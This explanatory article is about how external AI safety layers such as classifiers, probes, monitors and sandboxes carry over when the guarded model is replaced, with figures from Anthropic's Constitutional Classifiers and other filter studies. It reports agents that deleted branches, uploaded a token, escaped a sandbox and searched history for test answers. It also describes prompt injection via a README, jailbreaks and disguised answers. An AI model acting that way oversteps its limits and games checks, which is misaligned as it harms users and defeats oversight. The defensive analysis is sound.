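# Safety layers that do not depend on the AI model: what carries over when the model is replaced

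## Safety layers, the models beneath them, and what a replacement changes

A safety layer is a safeguard that operates outside an AI model and leaves the model unchanged. Examples include a filter that checks a chatbot's answers before the user sees them and a closed-off computing environment that keeps a coding agent away from the rest of a company's network. Developers also train models to refuse harmful requests, but the results of that training are lost when the model is replaced, while a safety layer can stay in place. AI companies now replace their models every few months, so a safeguard that keeps working through a replacement would greatly reduce repeated work and prevent a gap in protection for users.

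### From a model to a product

The base model is the trained AI model that a company builds a product on. In chatbots and coding agents, it is a large language model, a program whose behavior depends on billions of numbers called weights. Training sets the weights, and they normally stay fixed afterwards. The model takes in text, cut into short units called tokens, and produces more text one token at a time. It cannot open a file or send an email on its own.

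Other software supplies those abilities. *Unrolling the Codex agent loop* (Bolin, 2026) describes how this works in Codex, OpenAI's coding agent. A surrounding program, the harness, assembles a prompt from general instructions, a list of tools, a description of the working environment and the user's request, and sends it to the model. The model returns either a message to the user or a tool call, such as a command to run on the user's computer. The harness runs the command, adds the output to the prompt and queries the model again. This repeats until the model returns a message, sometimes after hundreds of tool calls. An agent is a model running in such a loop. Most of the harness can stay when the model is replaced, but Codex includes instructions written for particular models, so part of the prompt changes too.

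Safety training changes a model's weights. Developers show the model examples of good answers, or reward the kinds of answers that people prefer, until it refuses most dangerous requests. Nguyen, Kavumba and colleagues, in *Foundation Models as Guardrails*, contrast this with external guardrails, which an operator can update or swap without retraining the model. A replacement model has new weights, so its developer has to repeat the safety training and testing. According to the *International AI Safety Report* (2025), developers increasingly combine safeguards in training, in deployment and in monitoring after release, so that the failure of one does less damage. This approach is called defence-in-depth.

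### What can go wrong

Some of the danger comes from users. They may use a jailbreak, a prompting strategy that gets a model to give answers its safeguards should prevent, such as putting a request for weapon instructions inside a story.

In a prompt injection, the user is more often the victim. Someone hides instructions in content that an agent will read, such as a web page or a file, to redirect the agent.

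Agents can cause harm even without an attacker. Anthropic's *How we built Claude Code auto mode* lists incidents inside the company, which develops the Claude models. One agent misread an instruction and deleted branches (parallel versions of a code project) from a shared server. Another uploaded an engineer's access token to an internal computing cluster. Anthropic calls such behavior overeager, meaning that the agent is working on the user's task but goes beyond what the user authorized.

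### Where a layer can act

A safety layer can act on the model's input, the model's output, an action before it runs, or what the action can reach.

A classifier is a separate program, usually a smaller language model, that labels text or actions as allowed or not. Classifiers mostly work on the text going into and out of the guarded model. A probe is a small classifier that instead takes as input the model's internal activations, the numbers it computes on the way to an answer. Those numbers are specific to one set of weights, so a probe only barely counts as a layer outside the model.

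A monitor is a model or program that reviews an agent's actions or written reasoning for signs of trouble, while the agent works or afterwards. In trusted monitoring, developers use a model they consider safe, often a weaker one, to check the work of a stronger model that they do not assume is safe.

Permission systems decide whether to allow an agent's action before it runs. The decision can come from a person who clicks "approve", from fixed rules, or from a classifier used in place of the person.

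A sandbox is an isolated environment that limits the files, tools and networks an agent can reach. These limits apply whether or not an action is wise. If a password never enters the sandbox, nothing the agent does inside it can leak the password.

Other designs keep untrusted text away from an agent's decisions. One model might read a web page and pass only a few structured facts to a second model, which chooses the next action without seeing the page.

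Anthropic's *How we contain Claude across products* instead groups safety layers by the component they protect, which can be the environment, the model, or the outside content that the agent reads. It puts classifiers and probes under "the model" with safety training, because all of them affect only what an agent tends to do, while limits on the environment determine what it is able to do. This grouping differs from the division between layers inside and outside the model, since a classifier is outside the model but is listed under "the model" here.

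### One request, step by step

Suppose a developer asks for an architecture diagram in a project's README, the file that introduces the project. The example is Bolin's, but the layers described below are those of Claude Code, Anthropic's coding agent, in auto mode.

If classifiers screen requests to the base model, they check this one first, and it passes. The model then issues a tool call to read the README. Reading a file changes nothing, so the file-reading tool is on a fixed list of safe tools and the call needs no further approval.

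A scanner checks the file's contents before they enter the agent's prompt. Suppose an outsider has planted a line in the README telling the agent to send the project's password file to a web address "for validation". If the scanner flags the line, it adds a warning next to the text, but the agent still receives the text.

Next the model edits the README. Auto mode allows edits inside the project folder without a classifier check, since the developer can review and undo them later.

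Suppose the scanner missed the planted line and the model issues a command to send the passwords to an outside address. Such commands go to a classifier that receives the user's messages and the agent's tool calls, but not the agent's explanations or the contents of files. The classifier can assess the command without the planted line, because the user asked for a diagram, which doesn't require sending passwords anywhere. It should block the command, and the harness then tells the agent to look for a safer approach.

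If the classifier also fails, a sandbox may still stop the leak, provided the developer is running one. Claude Code's sandbox allows reading, allows writing inside the workspace and denies network access by default, so the command would run but would not send the passwords out. Finally, the model writes its message to the developer, and any classifier on outgoing text checks that too.

Some safety layers cannot detect certain attacks. In a controlled exercise in February 2026, an Anthropic researcher persuaded an employee by email to run a prompt that looked like routine setup work. One step asked Claude to read the employee's cloud credentials and send them to an outside address. Anthropic reran the prompt 25 times, and Claude sent the credentials 24 times. The instruction came from the user, so a check that compares actions with the user's wishes had no mismatch to detect. Anthropic concluded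 that only limits on network and file access would stop such an attack.

### Two kinds of error

A classifier's false positive rate is the share of harmless items it blocks, and its false negative rate is the share of harmful items it lets through. Many classifiers give each item a score, say from 0 to 1, and block everything above a decision threshold that the operator picks.

A classifier might screen 1,000 harmless actions and 10 harmful ones. With its threshold at 0.5, it blocks 50 of the harmless actions and 9 of the harmful ones, for a false positive rate of 5% and a false negative rate of 10%. Because harmful actions are rare, 50 of the 59 blocked actions are harmless. The operator gets complaints and raises the threshold to 0.8. The classifier then blocks only 4 harmless actions (0.4%) but misses 3 of the 10 harmful ones (30%).

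If a new model's harmless actions score slightly higher, the same threshold of 0.8 might block 30 out of 1,000 of them. The classifier's false positive rate would then have risen from 0.4% to 3%, even though the classifier itself had not changed.

Real systems face the same trade-off. Anthropic tested auto mode's classifier on 10,000 tool calls from its own staff's work and on 52 real overeager actions. A fast first check alone blocked 8.5% of the ordinary calls and missed 6.6% of the overeager ones. Adding a slower check that reconsiders whatever the first one flags cut false positives to 0.4% but raised misses to 17%. The 17% is rough because there were only 52 cases, and a standard 95% confidence interval runs from about 9% to 30%.

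### What changes when the model does

Model replacement means putting a new base model under an existing product. In the code, this can be a one-line edit that changes the old model's name to the new one's. A layer around the model may then have to deal with differences in the model's output format, tendencies and abilities.

Writing style is the easiest change to notice, and it can shift in either direction between models. Anthropic's *Best practices for using Claude Opus 4.7 with Claude Code* (2026) tells users to expect shorter answers to simple questions than Opus 4.6 gave. Three months later, Anthropic's migration guide for Opus 5 told developers that its answers would be longer than those of Opus 4.8. Opus 4.7 also delegated less work to subagents (additional agents that take on part of a task), whereas Opus 5 delegated more. Anthropic says the next model, Opus 5.5, writes more clearly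 and avoids jargon.

Successive Claude models have shown customers less of their reasoning. Claude Sonnet 3.7, released in February 2025, could show its reasoning step by step. The Claude 4 models, released in May 2025, returned a summary by default. By the time of Claude Fable 5, in June 2026, customers could not get the raw reasoning at all and received a summary only if they asked for one, according to Anthropic's *Claude Platform release notes*. An outside monitor built to read the full reasoning would have lost its input over these releases.

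New models also produce new kinds of output. Replies from Opus 5 can begin with a reasoning block, which is often empty, whereas replies from Opus 4.8 began with text by default. Anthropic warns that programs that treat the first block as the answer will break. A text filter written that way would often check an empty string. The range of available actions also grows. Since August 2026, developers have been able to give several Claude models a standard set of tools for operating a web browser, and since October, an agent on Anthropic's hosted service has been able to write a program that runs many other agents in phases.

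Tasks get longer. In *Auto mode is now the default in Claude Code* (2026), Anthropic says that models such as Opus 5 are practical to leave running for hours. A longer run contains more actions, so the same error rate per action produces more errors per task.

Anthropic reports that more capable models make fewer plain mistakes but are also better at finding routes to a goal that nobody thought to forbid. Claude models have escaped a sandbox to finish a task and searched a project's history for the answers to a coding test.

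Replacing a model can also change its price, speed and token counts. Opus 5 costs $5 per million input tokens and $25 per million output tokens, while Opus 5.5 costs $4 and $20. If a classifier's cost stays the same, it takes up a larger share of the bill when the model it guards gets cheaper. Some models also have a fast mode that produces output up to two and a half times as quickly, which leaves less time for a check that has to keep up with the output. Since Opus 4.7, Claude models with the new tokenizer, which splits text into tokens, count roughly 30% more tokens for the same text.

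Some replacements change much less. Anthropic calls the step from Fable 5 to Fable 5.1 "mostly drop-in", with the same tokenizer and price per token, but its guide still lists three differences in how the model behaves in an agent loop.

### How often it happens

Anthropic's Opus line shows the pace. The dates come from Anthropic's release notes.

| Model | Release | Days since the previous one |
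|---|---|---|
| Claude Opus 4 | May 22, 2025 | – |
| Claude Opus 4.1 | August 5, 2025 | 75 |
| Claude Opus 4.5 | November 24, 2025 | 111 |
| Claude Opus 4.6 | February 5, 2026 | 73 |
| Claude Opus 4.7 | April 16, 2026 | 70 |
| Claude Opus 4.8 | May 28, 2026 | 42 |
| Claude Opus 5 | July 24, 2026 | 57 |
| Claude Opus 5.5 | September 22, 2026 | 60 |

That makes seven successors in sixteen months, an average of one every ten weeks. Anthropic also started the more capable Fable line, releasing Fable 5 on June 9, 2026, Fable 5.1 on September 1 and Fable 5.2 on November 9. Anthropic's *Claude Opus 5* page already lists that model as "legacy" and advises customers to consider moving to Opus 5.5.

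Companies that rent Claude from Anthropic can skip new releases, but they cannot keep the same model indefinitely. Under the policy in Anthropic's *Model deprecations*, customers get at least 60 days' notice before a publicly released model retires, and requests to it fail after the retirement date. Opus 4 lasted just under thirteen months and Opus 4.1 exactly twelve. At that rate, a company that skips every optional upgrade will still have to change models about once a year. A company that runs an openly downloadable model on its own machines can keep it as long as it likes.

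## What it means for a layer not to depend on the model

A company that has to change models about once a year needs to know which of its safety layers will still work afterwards. Developers often call a layer "model-agnostic", but the term can guarantee very little. *Predict, Don't React* (Kavumba, Wataoka and colleagues, 2026) uses it for StreamGuard, a filter that needs only the text of an answer and no access to the model that wrote it. Such a filter will run beside a new model, but that doesn't show how much of the new model's harmful text it will catch.

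### A guarantee for a class of models

A safety layer gives a guarantee when harmful events stay below some rate with the layer in place. The event might be a weapon recipe reaching a user, or a password leaving a company's network. Write r(m) for the rate of harmful events when the layer surrounds model m. The layer guarantees a limit ε for a class of models M if

r(m) ≤ ε for every model m in M.

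The wider the class M, the more portable the layer.

Portability depends on the limit set for harmful events. A layer might keep ten models below one harmful event per thousand tasks but only two of them below one per million. Portability also depends on the conditions of use, since new attackers or new tools can raise r(m) even if the model stays the same. A layer that blocks everything would meet any limit with every model, because its rate of harmful events is zero, but it would be useless. The guarantee therefore also needs a limit on the false positive rate.

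Testing can establish a guarantee only for the models tested, so a claim about all models needs an argument based on how the layer works. *From Refusal to Recovery* (Pandya, Bland and colleagues) offers such an argument, using an idea from control theory, the branch of engineering behind autopilots. Its safety filter has a monitor that scores each action an agent proposes, a fallback policy that supplies a safer action, and a rule that switches to the fallback when the score is too low.

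In their main experiment, a language model steers a simulated car. The safety margin at any moment is the distance to the nearest obstacle or road edge. For each situation, an ideal monitor finds the way of steering that keeps the smallest future margin as large as possible:

V = max over ways of steering (min over time (margin)).

If V is zero or more, at least one way of steering avoids a crash. The filter allows an action only if a safe way to continue remains afterward.

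This formula has no term for the guarded model's behavior. The car stays safe whichever model proposes the actions, provided that the car starts in a safe position, the monitor is exact, and every action passes through the filter. Under these conditions, the class M contains every model.

ReGuard, the filter that Pandya and colleagues trained, is an approximation. They fine-tuned a small model from Meta's open Llama family to act as both monitor and fallback, then placed it, unchanged, around three Llama models of different sizes. With all three, more drives reached the goal safely than with the other guardrails they tried. But when ReGuard steered the car by itself, 18.8% of drives failed, compared with 13.2% for a version with direct access to the simulator's state. Pandya and colleagues say the same guardrail fits "any AI model". Tests on three models from one family, in a driving simulator,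 are weak evidence for that, and the theoretical argument requires an exact monitor.

### Interface, behavior and capability

A layer has interface dependence if it relies on the form of the model's inputs and outputs. For example, a filter that checks only the first block of a reply would often fail after a switch to Claude Opus 5. A few test requests will usually reveal such a problem.

A safety filter can perform much worse on one kind of input than on another. *UNIGUARD* (Pham, Vu and colleagues, 2026) tested a small text filter, Qwen3Guard-Gen-0.6B, using the F1 score, which combines the share of harmful items caught with the share of flagged items that are harmful. A perfect score is 100. The filter scored between 65.5 and 86.0 on four collections of ordinary chatbot answers, but 9.8 on ATBench, a collection of records of agents using tools.

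The harms in ATBench also differ, so format may not explain the whole drop. Pham and colleagues then rewrote 1,000 safety cases in several formats, including conversations and agent records, and retrained the filter on them. Its ATBench score rose to 66.4, while its scores on ordinary prompts and answers fell by only 0.35 points on average. This suggests that unfamiliar formats caused much of the drop.

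Behavior dependence means that a layer relies on what the model tends to produce. A filter may work well because the old model states harmful instructions plainly, and work less well on a new model that places them inside a long story. The filter keeps running with no visible fault, so the operator learns of the higher error rate only by labeling a sample of the new model's output.

A safety layer has a capability dependence when it relies on the model being unable to do something. For instance, a monitor that checks an agent's written reasoning works best if the agent cannot carry out a complicated harmful plan without writing it down. A model can have an ability for months before a task calls for it, so ordinary use may not expose this dependence, and testers have to try to bring the ability out.

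### Five layers compared

The ratings in this table are judgments from how each layer works, not measurements.

| Layer | Interface dependence | Behavior dependence | Capability dependence |
|---|---|---|---|
| Text filter | Low | High | Some |
| Qwen3Guard's streaming version | Moderate | High | Some |
| Probe | Very high | High | Some |
| Rule in the system prompt | Low | Total | High |
| Virtual machine | Low | Low | High |

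A text filter can check any model that writes readable text, but it can work less well when a model behaves differently, such as by writing new kinds of text. Zhao, Yuan and colleagues (2025) found in *Qwen3Guard Technical Report* that written reasoning is harder to moderate than final answers because it is informal, unstructured and long. On final answers, their streaming filter raised its first flag in the same sentence as human annotators in nearly 86% of cases. When the text included reasoning, the filter caught the harmful content within 128 tokens in about 67% of cases. These figures measure different things, but the second is lower even though its test was looser. A text filter also depends somewhat on the model's capabilities, because a model might be able to write in a code that the user can decode and the filter cannot.

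Qwen3Guard's streaming version checks an answer token by token while the model is still producing it. Its input is a series of token IDs, the numbers that a tokenizer assigns to pieces of text. Each tokenizer has its own numbering, but the filter can guard a model that uses a different tokenizer from its own. Qwen, the Alibaba team that makes the filter, says it is best suited to models with Qwen3's tokenizer, and tells developers using other models to convert the text into Qwen3's tokens and feed them in as they arrive.

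The interface dependence therefore requires one conversion step. If that step is left out, an ID from a different tokenizer may stand for different text in Qwen3's numbering. The filter would then score text that the model never wrote, and the error could go unnoticed. This can happen even when the new model comes from the same developer. Qwen3's vocabulary has about 150,000 tokens, whereas Hugging Face's *Qwen3.5* documentation lists 248,320 for the next generation.

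A probe depends much more on the guarded model's interface, since its input is that model's internal activations. Kavumba and colleagues point out that such detectors work only with a particular model family and checkpoint (one saved version of the weights). If the new model produces a different number of activations, the old probe will not run. Even if the number matches, there is no reason to trust the probe's scores.

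A system prompt is a set of standing instructions that the operator places before the user's request. A rule such as "never send passwords outside the company" can be copied to almost any chat model in seconds. But no separate program enforces the rule, so it depends entirely on the guarded model's tendency to obey it and ability to apply it through a long task and recognize a disguised violation. Developers adjust such text for each model, as OpenAI does with Codex. The rule is outside the model's weights but takes effect only through them, so it is at best a borderline safety layer.

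Another experiment by Pandya and colleagues illustrates the drawback of having to persuade the model. A Llama model played a human driver, and ReGuard could only give it advice. The researchers gave ReGuard the correct steering action, so it only had to phrase the advice. With an ordinary simulated driver, the advice cut failed drives from 54.7% to 25.4%. With a driver told to heed only advice that seemed particularly urgent, it cut them from 67.8% to 57.1%. The same Llama model played both drivers, and only its instructions differed.

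The agent's commands run in a virtual machine, which is a software imitation of a separate computer. If the virtual machine has no network connection, it blocks password leaks regardless of the new model's writing style and habits. This guarantee holds for any model that cannot find a flaw in the virtual machine's software or settings, but a more capable model may find one.

The virtual machine's guarantee also covers fewer kinds of harm. The machine can keep a password from leaving it, but it can't stop a chatbot from explaining to a user how to make a weapon. Comparing the portability of two layers therefore makes sense only for the same harmful event.

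### Why an unchanged filter can get worse

A filter's miss rate, or false negative rate, is an average over different kinds of harmful output. If kind k makes up a share p of the model's harmful output, and the filter misses a fraction q of that kind, then

overall miss rate = p₁q₁ + p₂q₂ + p₃q₃ + …

The values of q describe the filter's performance on each kind. The values of p come from the guarded model and the people using it, so a new model can change the total even if every q stays the same.

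In an invented example, a filter misses 2% of plain harmful text and 30% of harmful text in an unusual format, such as a table of abbreviations. Unusual formats make up 5% of the old model's harmful output and 30% of the new model's, and the rest is plain.

| | Plain text | Unusual format | Overall miss rate |
|---|---|---|---|
| Old model | 0.95 × 2% = 1.9% | 0.05 × 30% = 1.5% | 3.4% |
| New model | 0.70 × 2% = 1.4% | 0.30 × 30% = 9.0% | 10.4% |

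The miss rate has tripled, although nobody has changed the filter. If the operator's limit is a miss rate of 5%, the filter meets it only for models whose harmful output includes less than about 11% of the unusual kind. To meet the limit for every mix, the filter would have to miss no more than 5% of each kind. Even that would not cover a kind of output the operator had never tested.

Harm can fall even when a filter's miss rate rises. Suppose the old model produces 100 harmful answers per million and the new one only 20. The filter lets through 3.4 harmful answers per million from the old model and about 2 from the new one. Users are safer only because the model improved. An operator who tracks only the harmful answers that reach users would not notice that the filter had become weaker.

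Real filters have uneven miss rates too. *HaloGuard 2.0* (Lenin, Sangameswaran and S, 2026) tested its filter on six collections of answers with one fixed decision rule. The filter missed 6.4% of the harmful answers in XSTest-Response and 30.1% in WildGuardTest. The first figure is rough because it represents 5 misses among about 78 harmful answers. Some of the difference may also come from wrong labels in the test collections. When the team reviewed 3,107 errors of an earlier version, it judged that 19.4% involved such labels. The share of harmless answers wrongly flagged ranged from 4.9% in WildGuardTest to 27.0% in Aegis 2.0, so a change in the mix of harmless answers can also change how often a filter blocks them.

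The multilingual version of HaloGuard 2.0 stops an answer only after three tokens in a row score above a threshold, so it cannot stop a harmful answer of one or two tokens. Lenin and colleagues note that average scores do not reveal this type of weakness, because few test collections contain many short harmful answers. If an operator switched to a model that answered more briefly, more of these harmful answers could get past the filter.

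A new model can also change the miss rate within a single kind of output. Lenin and colleagues tested their filter for this with pairs of answers to the same question, one safe and one harmful. The first version classified only 13.9% of the pairs correctly. Nearly all the harmful answers in its training data were harmful from the first token, so it could score well by judging the question and ignoring the answer. This works as long as the guarded model gives harmful answers to harmful questions, but if a new model refused those questions, the filter would block the refusals.

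In an early attempt at a repair, the team trained the filter on new pairs in which one model had written the safe answers and a different model the harmful ones. The filter then classified 88% of held-out pairs correctly, but its average F1 score on the six test collections rose by only 0.16 points. Lenin and colleagues attribute part of this gap to another shortcut: the filter could classify answers by which model's writing style they had instead of by whether they were harmful. They afterwards had the same model write both answers in each pair.

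### What survives a replacement

When the model is replaced, a safety layer's artifact, recipe and guarantee can carry over, but not necessarily together. The artifact is the layer itself, such as a trained filter or a configured virtual machine. The recipe is the method that produced it, including the training data and the tests. The guarantee is the level of safety the layer provided.

In the invented example above, the operator keeps the same filter (the artifact), but it no longer meets the 5% limit (the guarantee). This is risky because the product still appears protected.

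A probe trained on the old model is of no use on the new one, but its developers can reuse their method and labeled examples. They can run the examples through the new model, record its activations and train another probe. They then have to measure the error rates again, since the old figures were for a different probe and model.

StreamGuard's training method was tested and carried over when the model inside the filter changed, though the test did not change the guarded model. To estimate how risky a partial answer was, Kavumba and colleagues had four language models complete it four times each. An existing filter scored the sixteen results, and the average score became the training target. Each target was tied to a piece of text rather than to a token position specific to one tokenizer, so the team could reuse the targets to train filters built on other model families.

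The recipe worked on Google's Gemma models, but the results varied with size. The original filter, which used Llama and had one billion weights, missed 5.5% of harmful answers in a streaming test and wrongly flagged 6.3% of harmless answers in a separate test. A Gemma filter of the same size did better on both, with 3.5% and 5.2%. A smaller Gemma filter, with 0.3 billion weights, missed 4.8% but wrongly flagged 11.6%. An operator willing to wrongly flag at most 10% of harmless answers could have used the first two filters but not the third.

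A recipe for building a filter can also depend on particular models. When Kavumba and colleagues took all the completions from one Llama model, the resulting filter missed 4.6% of harmful answers. When they took them all from one Qwen model, it missed 7.8%. A team that repeats the recipe years later, when the original models are no longer available, may therefore get a different filter.

Sometimes the method for building a safety layer can't be reused with a new model. Training a probe, for example, requires access to the model's activations, which a company has if it runs an open model on its own machines. If the company switches to a rented model whose provider returns only text, it can't use its existing probe or train a new one.

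## How text classifiers are built, and what keeping them outside the model costs

A filter that needs only text can stay in place when a company moves to a new model, but it takes more computation than a probe. The filter is usually a second language model, which has to process the conversation again, while a probe reuses numbers the guarded model has already computed. Anthropic has tried both in its Constitutional Classifiers, which block help with chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear weapons. In 2025 the classifiers were separate models that processed only text. By January 2026, the stage that needed the least computation took its input from inside the guarded model.

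### From written rules to a working filter

In *Constitutional Classifiers*, Sharma, Tong and colleagues (2025) start with a constitution, a list of plain-language rules about what the filter should block and allow. Their chemical-weapons constitution blocks help with obtaining, making or spreading the most tightly controlled chemicals. It allows explanations of common medicines, cleaning products and school chemistry. The filter does not cover other crimes, such as counterfeiting, so it protects against only one kind of harm.

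A language model then writes the training examples. Anthropic used a version of Claude that had not been trained to refuse, so that it would produce harmful requests and answers as well as harmless ones. Another model removed any refusals. The team made more examples by translating and paraphrasing the existing ones and adding known jailbreaks to them. None of these steps requires access to the guarded model, so the examples remain usable when that model changes.

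Next, the team built two classifiers by fine-tuning (further training) Claude Haiku 3.5, a small and cheap model, on the new examples. The team used a version of Haiku from before its safety training, because versions that already refused some requests learned the constitution's definition of harm less well.

The input classifier receives a question about whether the user's request is harmful, with the request included, and its prediction of the next word is the verdict. The output classifier scores the guarded model's answer after each token. Each score estimates, from the text so far, whether the complete answer will be harmful. If a score passes a threshold, the system stops the answer.

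The team set the thresholds last, trying many pairs and keeping the one that blocked the most jailbreaks without blocking too many harmless conversations. For longer conversations from WildChat, a public collection of real chatbot conversations, the limit was a false positive rate 0.5 percentage points above that of the model alone. The limits were looser for single questions and for a set of harmless prompts that look dangerous.

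These limits apply to the whole system, including the guarded model's own refusals, so the operator has to recheck the thresholds after replacing the model.

### What the first version cost

Sharma and colleagues placed these classifiers around an updated Claude Sonnet 3.5. Automated jailbreaks succeeded 86% of the time without the classifiers and less than 5% of the time with them. Across 5,000 ordinary conversations, the classifiers raised the refusal rate by 0.38 percentage points, or about 19 more refusals. Chemists would have been affected more, because the classifiers wrongly flagged 26% of a set of graduate-level chemistry questions.

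The classifiers also added 23.7% to the cost of running the model. The team calculated this from Anthropic's public prices:

added cost = cost of running the classifiers ÷ cost of running the guarded model.

An average conversation had about 19,300 tokens of input and 600 of output, so checking the input made up nearly all of the classifiers' cost. If the guarded model cost 20% less, the same classifiers would add about 30% to its cost.

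Before building this version, Anthropic had people attack a much stricter prototype and offered up to $15,000 for a universal jailbreak, a single strategy that works on most harmful questions in a field. About 183 people spent more than 3,000 hours in total on the attempt. Nobody got answers to all ten test questions with even half the detail that a model without safeguards would give. One apparent success came from a software fault that let up to 128 more tokens through after the classifier had flagged an answer. But the prototype also refused about 44% of ordinary traffic, which made it useless as a product.

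### Checking the question and the answer together

A year later, *Constitutional Classifiers++* (Cunningham, Wei and colleagues, 2026) reported two weaknesses in this design. Attackers could scatter pieces of a harmful request through harmless text. They could also get the model to disguise its answer so that it seemed harmless to anyone who had not read the question. The output classifier never received the question and often could not decode the answer.

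The team replaced the two classifiers with an exchange classifier, which checks the answer together with the question while the model is still writing. This took no special training, because the existing input classifier, made from Haiku 3.5, also worked on whole exchanges. The exchange classifier took 50% more compute to run than the earlier pair, because a larger model now processed the output.

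Paid testers then tried to get answers to eight questions about weapons. Cunningham and colleagues counted an attack as a high-risk vulnerability if it got answers to more than five of the questions that were at least half as detailed as those from a model without safeguards. The two-classifier system had 13 such vulnerabilities in 695,000 test queries, or 18.7 per million. The exchange classifier had 2 in 226,000 queries, or 8.8 per million.

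### Whether the guarded model affects the result

The guarded model also changed between these tests, from Claude Sonnet 3.7 with the two-classifier system to the more capable Claude Opus 4 with the exchange classifier. Cunningham and colleagues believe this hardly affected the comparison, because Sharma and colleagues had shown that a system's robustness depends mainly on its classifiers. If that is right, an operator could replace the guarded model without losing much protection.

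Classifiers reduced the success rate of attacks far more than safety training did in a test on a sample of the prompts that testers wrote for the 2025 prototype. The attacks succeeded about 16% of the time on a model without safety training. Safety training lowered this to 14%, adding an input classifier lowered it to 2%, and adding both classifiers lowered it to 0.5%.

However, this test compared one model with and without safety training, not a weaker model with a stronger one. The prompts were also unusual because testers had often reworded the questions until they were nearly harmless, which probably explains why even the model without safety training gave few harmful answers.

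A model's capability could well matter, because disguising an answer usually makes it worse. Cunningham and colleagues gave Opus 4 a set of hard science questions. It normally answered 74% correctly, but only 32% and 49% under two attacks that disguise the answers. A more capable model might lose less accuracy, so an attack that got useless answers from the old model could get dangerous ones from the new model, even with the same classifier. Better safety training in the new model would reduce this risk.

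The number of vulnerabilities is also small. The exchange classifier had two in 226,000 queries, compared with about four expected at the two-classifier system's rate. If the systems were equally robust, a difference at least this large in the exchange classifier's favor would occur by chance about a quarter of the time. Neither team reports a direct test, which would run the same attacks against the same classifiers around two different models.

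### Replacing the classifier's own model

A classifier built from a language model can also benefit when a newer model replaces the one it was built from. For its next system, Anthropic kept its standard training method but replaced the exchange classifier built from Haiku 3.5 with one built from Haiku 4.5. This change alone cut the computation required to about a third of what it had been.

The new system was also a cascade, in which a classifier that uses little compute checks every exchange and passes the suspicious ones to a more accurate classifier. The first classifier can have a high false positive rate because it never blocks anything itself.

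In Anthropic's cascade, the cheap classifier cost about a third as much per exchange as the accurate one, and it passed on about 10% of the traffic. If the accurate classifier costs 1 unit per exchange, the average cost is

1/3 + (0.10 × 1) = 0.43 units.

The cheap classifier accounts for 77% of that. Any large further saving therefore had to come from the cheap stage.

### How a probe works

Anthropic replaced the cheap classifier with a probe. For each token, the guarded model computes many activations, a₁, a₂ and so on. The probe multiplies each one by a weight and adds up the results, along with a constant b:

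z = w₁a₁ + w₂a₂ + w₃a₃ + … + b.

The sigmoid function then turns z into a score between 0 and 1:

score = 1 / (1 + e^(−z)).

Suppose a probe reads only three activations, 2, −1 and 0.5, with weights 0.9, 0.4 and 1.2, and b is −1. Then z = 1.8 − 0.4 + 0.6 − 1 = 1, and the score is 0.73. A real probe has far more weights. Anthropic's version uses activations from every layer, or successive stage of computation, of the guarded model, and it performed worse with fewer layers.

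Training sets the probe's weights from exchanges that each have a single label. A harmful answer may open with several harmless sentences, and the probe should give those a low score. Training therefore focuses on the tokens with the highest scores, and barely penalizes the probe for low scores on a harmless opening. It also averages z over 16 tokens so that one odd token doesn't trigger a false alarm.

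A probe needs very little computation because the guarded model has already produced the activations. Cunningham and colleagues estimate that a probe on Gemma 3 27B, an open model from Google, would need about 377,000 arithmetic operations per token. A separate classifier with 4 billion weights would need about 8 billion, roughly 20,000 times as many.

An earlier Anthropic study by Cunningham, Peng and colleagues, *Cost-Effective Constitutional Classifiers via Representation Re-use*, found that a probe performed about as well as a separate classifier 2% the size of the guarded model. The 2026 probe did better. On about 7,000 exchanges from human testers, a probe on Claude Sonnet 4 almost matched the Haiku 4.5 classifier, although it flagged more harmless scientific requests. Averaging their outputs protected better than either alone because they tended to make different mistakes.

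### The combined system

In the final version, a probe checks every exchange with Claude Sonnet 4.5 and sends about 5.5% of the traffic to the Haiku 4.5 classifier. For those exchanges, the system combines the two results before applying a threshold:

final z = 0.55 × probe's z + 0.45 × classifier's z.

The table compares the four systems that Cunningham and colleagues tested. It sets the computing cost of the two-classifier system at 100.

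| System | Guarded model | High-risk vulnerabilities | Computing cost | Traffic refused |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Input and output classifiers | Sonnet 3.7 | 13 in 695,000 queries | 100 | 0.073% |
| Exchange classifier | Opus 4 | 2 in 226,000 | 150 | 0.038% |
| Text-only cascade | Opus 4 | 5 in 569,000 | 27.8 | 0.036% |
| Probe and text classifier | Sonnet 4.5 | 1 in 198,000 | 3.5 | 0.050% |

The combined system uses about one-fortieth of the compute of the exchange classifier and one-eighth that of the text-only cascade. Anthropic's *Next-generation Constitutional Classifiers* estimates that using it to guard Opus 4 would add roughly 1% to compute.

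In the 2026 comparison, the combined system refused 0.05% of traffic, about a third less than the two-classifier design's 0.073%. Anthropic reports an 87% drop because it compares the 0.05% with the 0.38% of 2025, but that older figure came from different classifiers, with a constitution that covered only chemical weapons. Both of the text-only systems that checked whole exchanges refused less than the combined system. Some of the refused requests may have been harmful, in which case the false positive rates are lower than these figures.

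Together, the three later systems had 8 vulnerabilities in 993,000 queries. If they were no more robust than the two-classifier design, a gap this large would occur by chance only about one time in twenty. So checking whole exchanges probably helps, but the newer guarded models could also have contributed to the difference. Anthropic also changed the rewards and half of the questions before testing the last two systems. Expert testers outside the bounty program found universal jailbreaks for the text-only cascade, using automated tools and a lot of effort.

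### What has to be redone for a new model

The probe provides the saving, but it also makes the system depend on the guarded model again. If Anthropic replaced Sonnet 4.5, it could keep the text classifier, but the probe would need new weights and a new threshold. Anthropic would also have to check whether the 0.55 and 0.45 in the formula still worked well.

Fitting the weights takes little data and computation. Cunningham and colleagues used about a quarter of their training exchanges and found that more did not help, and the computation was light enough that they could try several probes at once on the same activations.

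Google DeepMind's probes required even less data. Kramár, Engels and colleagues (2026), in *Building Production-Ready Probes For Gemini*, trained probes to detect requests for help with cyberattacks, using 3,175 labeled examples and the activations from one layer in the middle of the model. Once they had stored the activations, they could train the probes on much smaller machines than Gemini needs. Google now uses probes of this kind in Gemini.

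The probe that Reflection AI built for its model Beam is at the larger end. Alfano, Stein and colleagues (2026), in *Monitoring Activations for Real-Time Detection of Cyber Misuse*, trained it on about 52,000 conversations containing 2.1 billion tokens. Other models had written some of this text, which the team ran through Beam to get its activations. Old conversations reused in this way may not include the kinds of answers that a new model tends to give.

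Public prices allow a rough estimate of the computing cost. At Opus 5.5's price of $4 per million input tokens, one pass over 2.1 billion tokens would cost about $8,500. If Google's 3,175 examples averaged 10,000 tokens each, a pass over them would cost about $130. A developer running its own model would probably pay less per pass but might need several passes.

A new probe would need its own tests, and testing is likely to cost more than training. Testers spent more than 1,700 hours attacking Anthropic's combined system and could earn up to $35,000 for a universal jailbreak.

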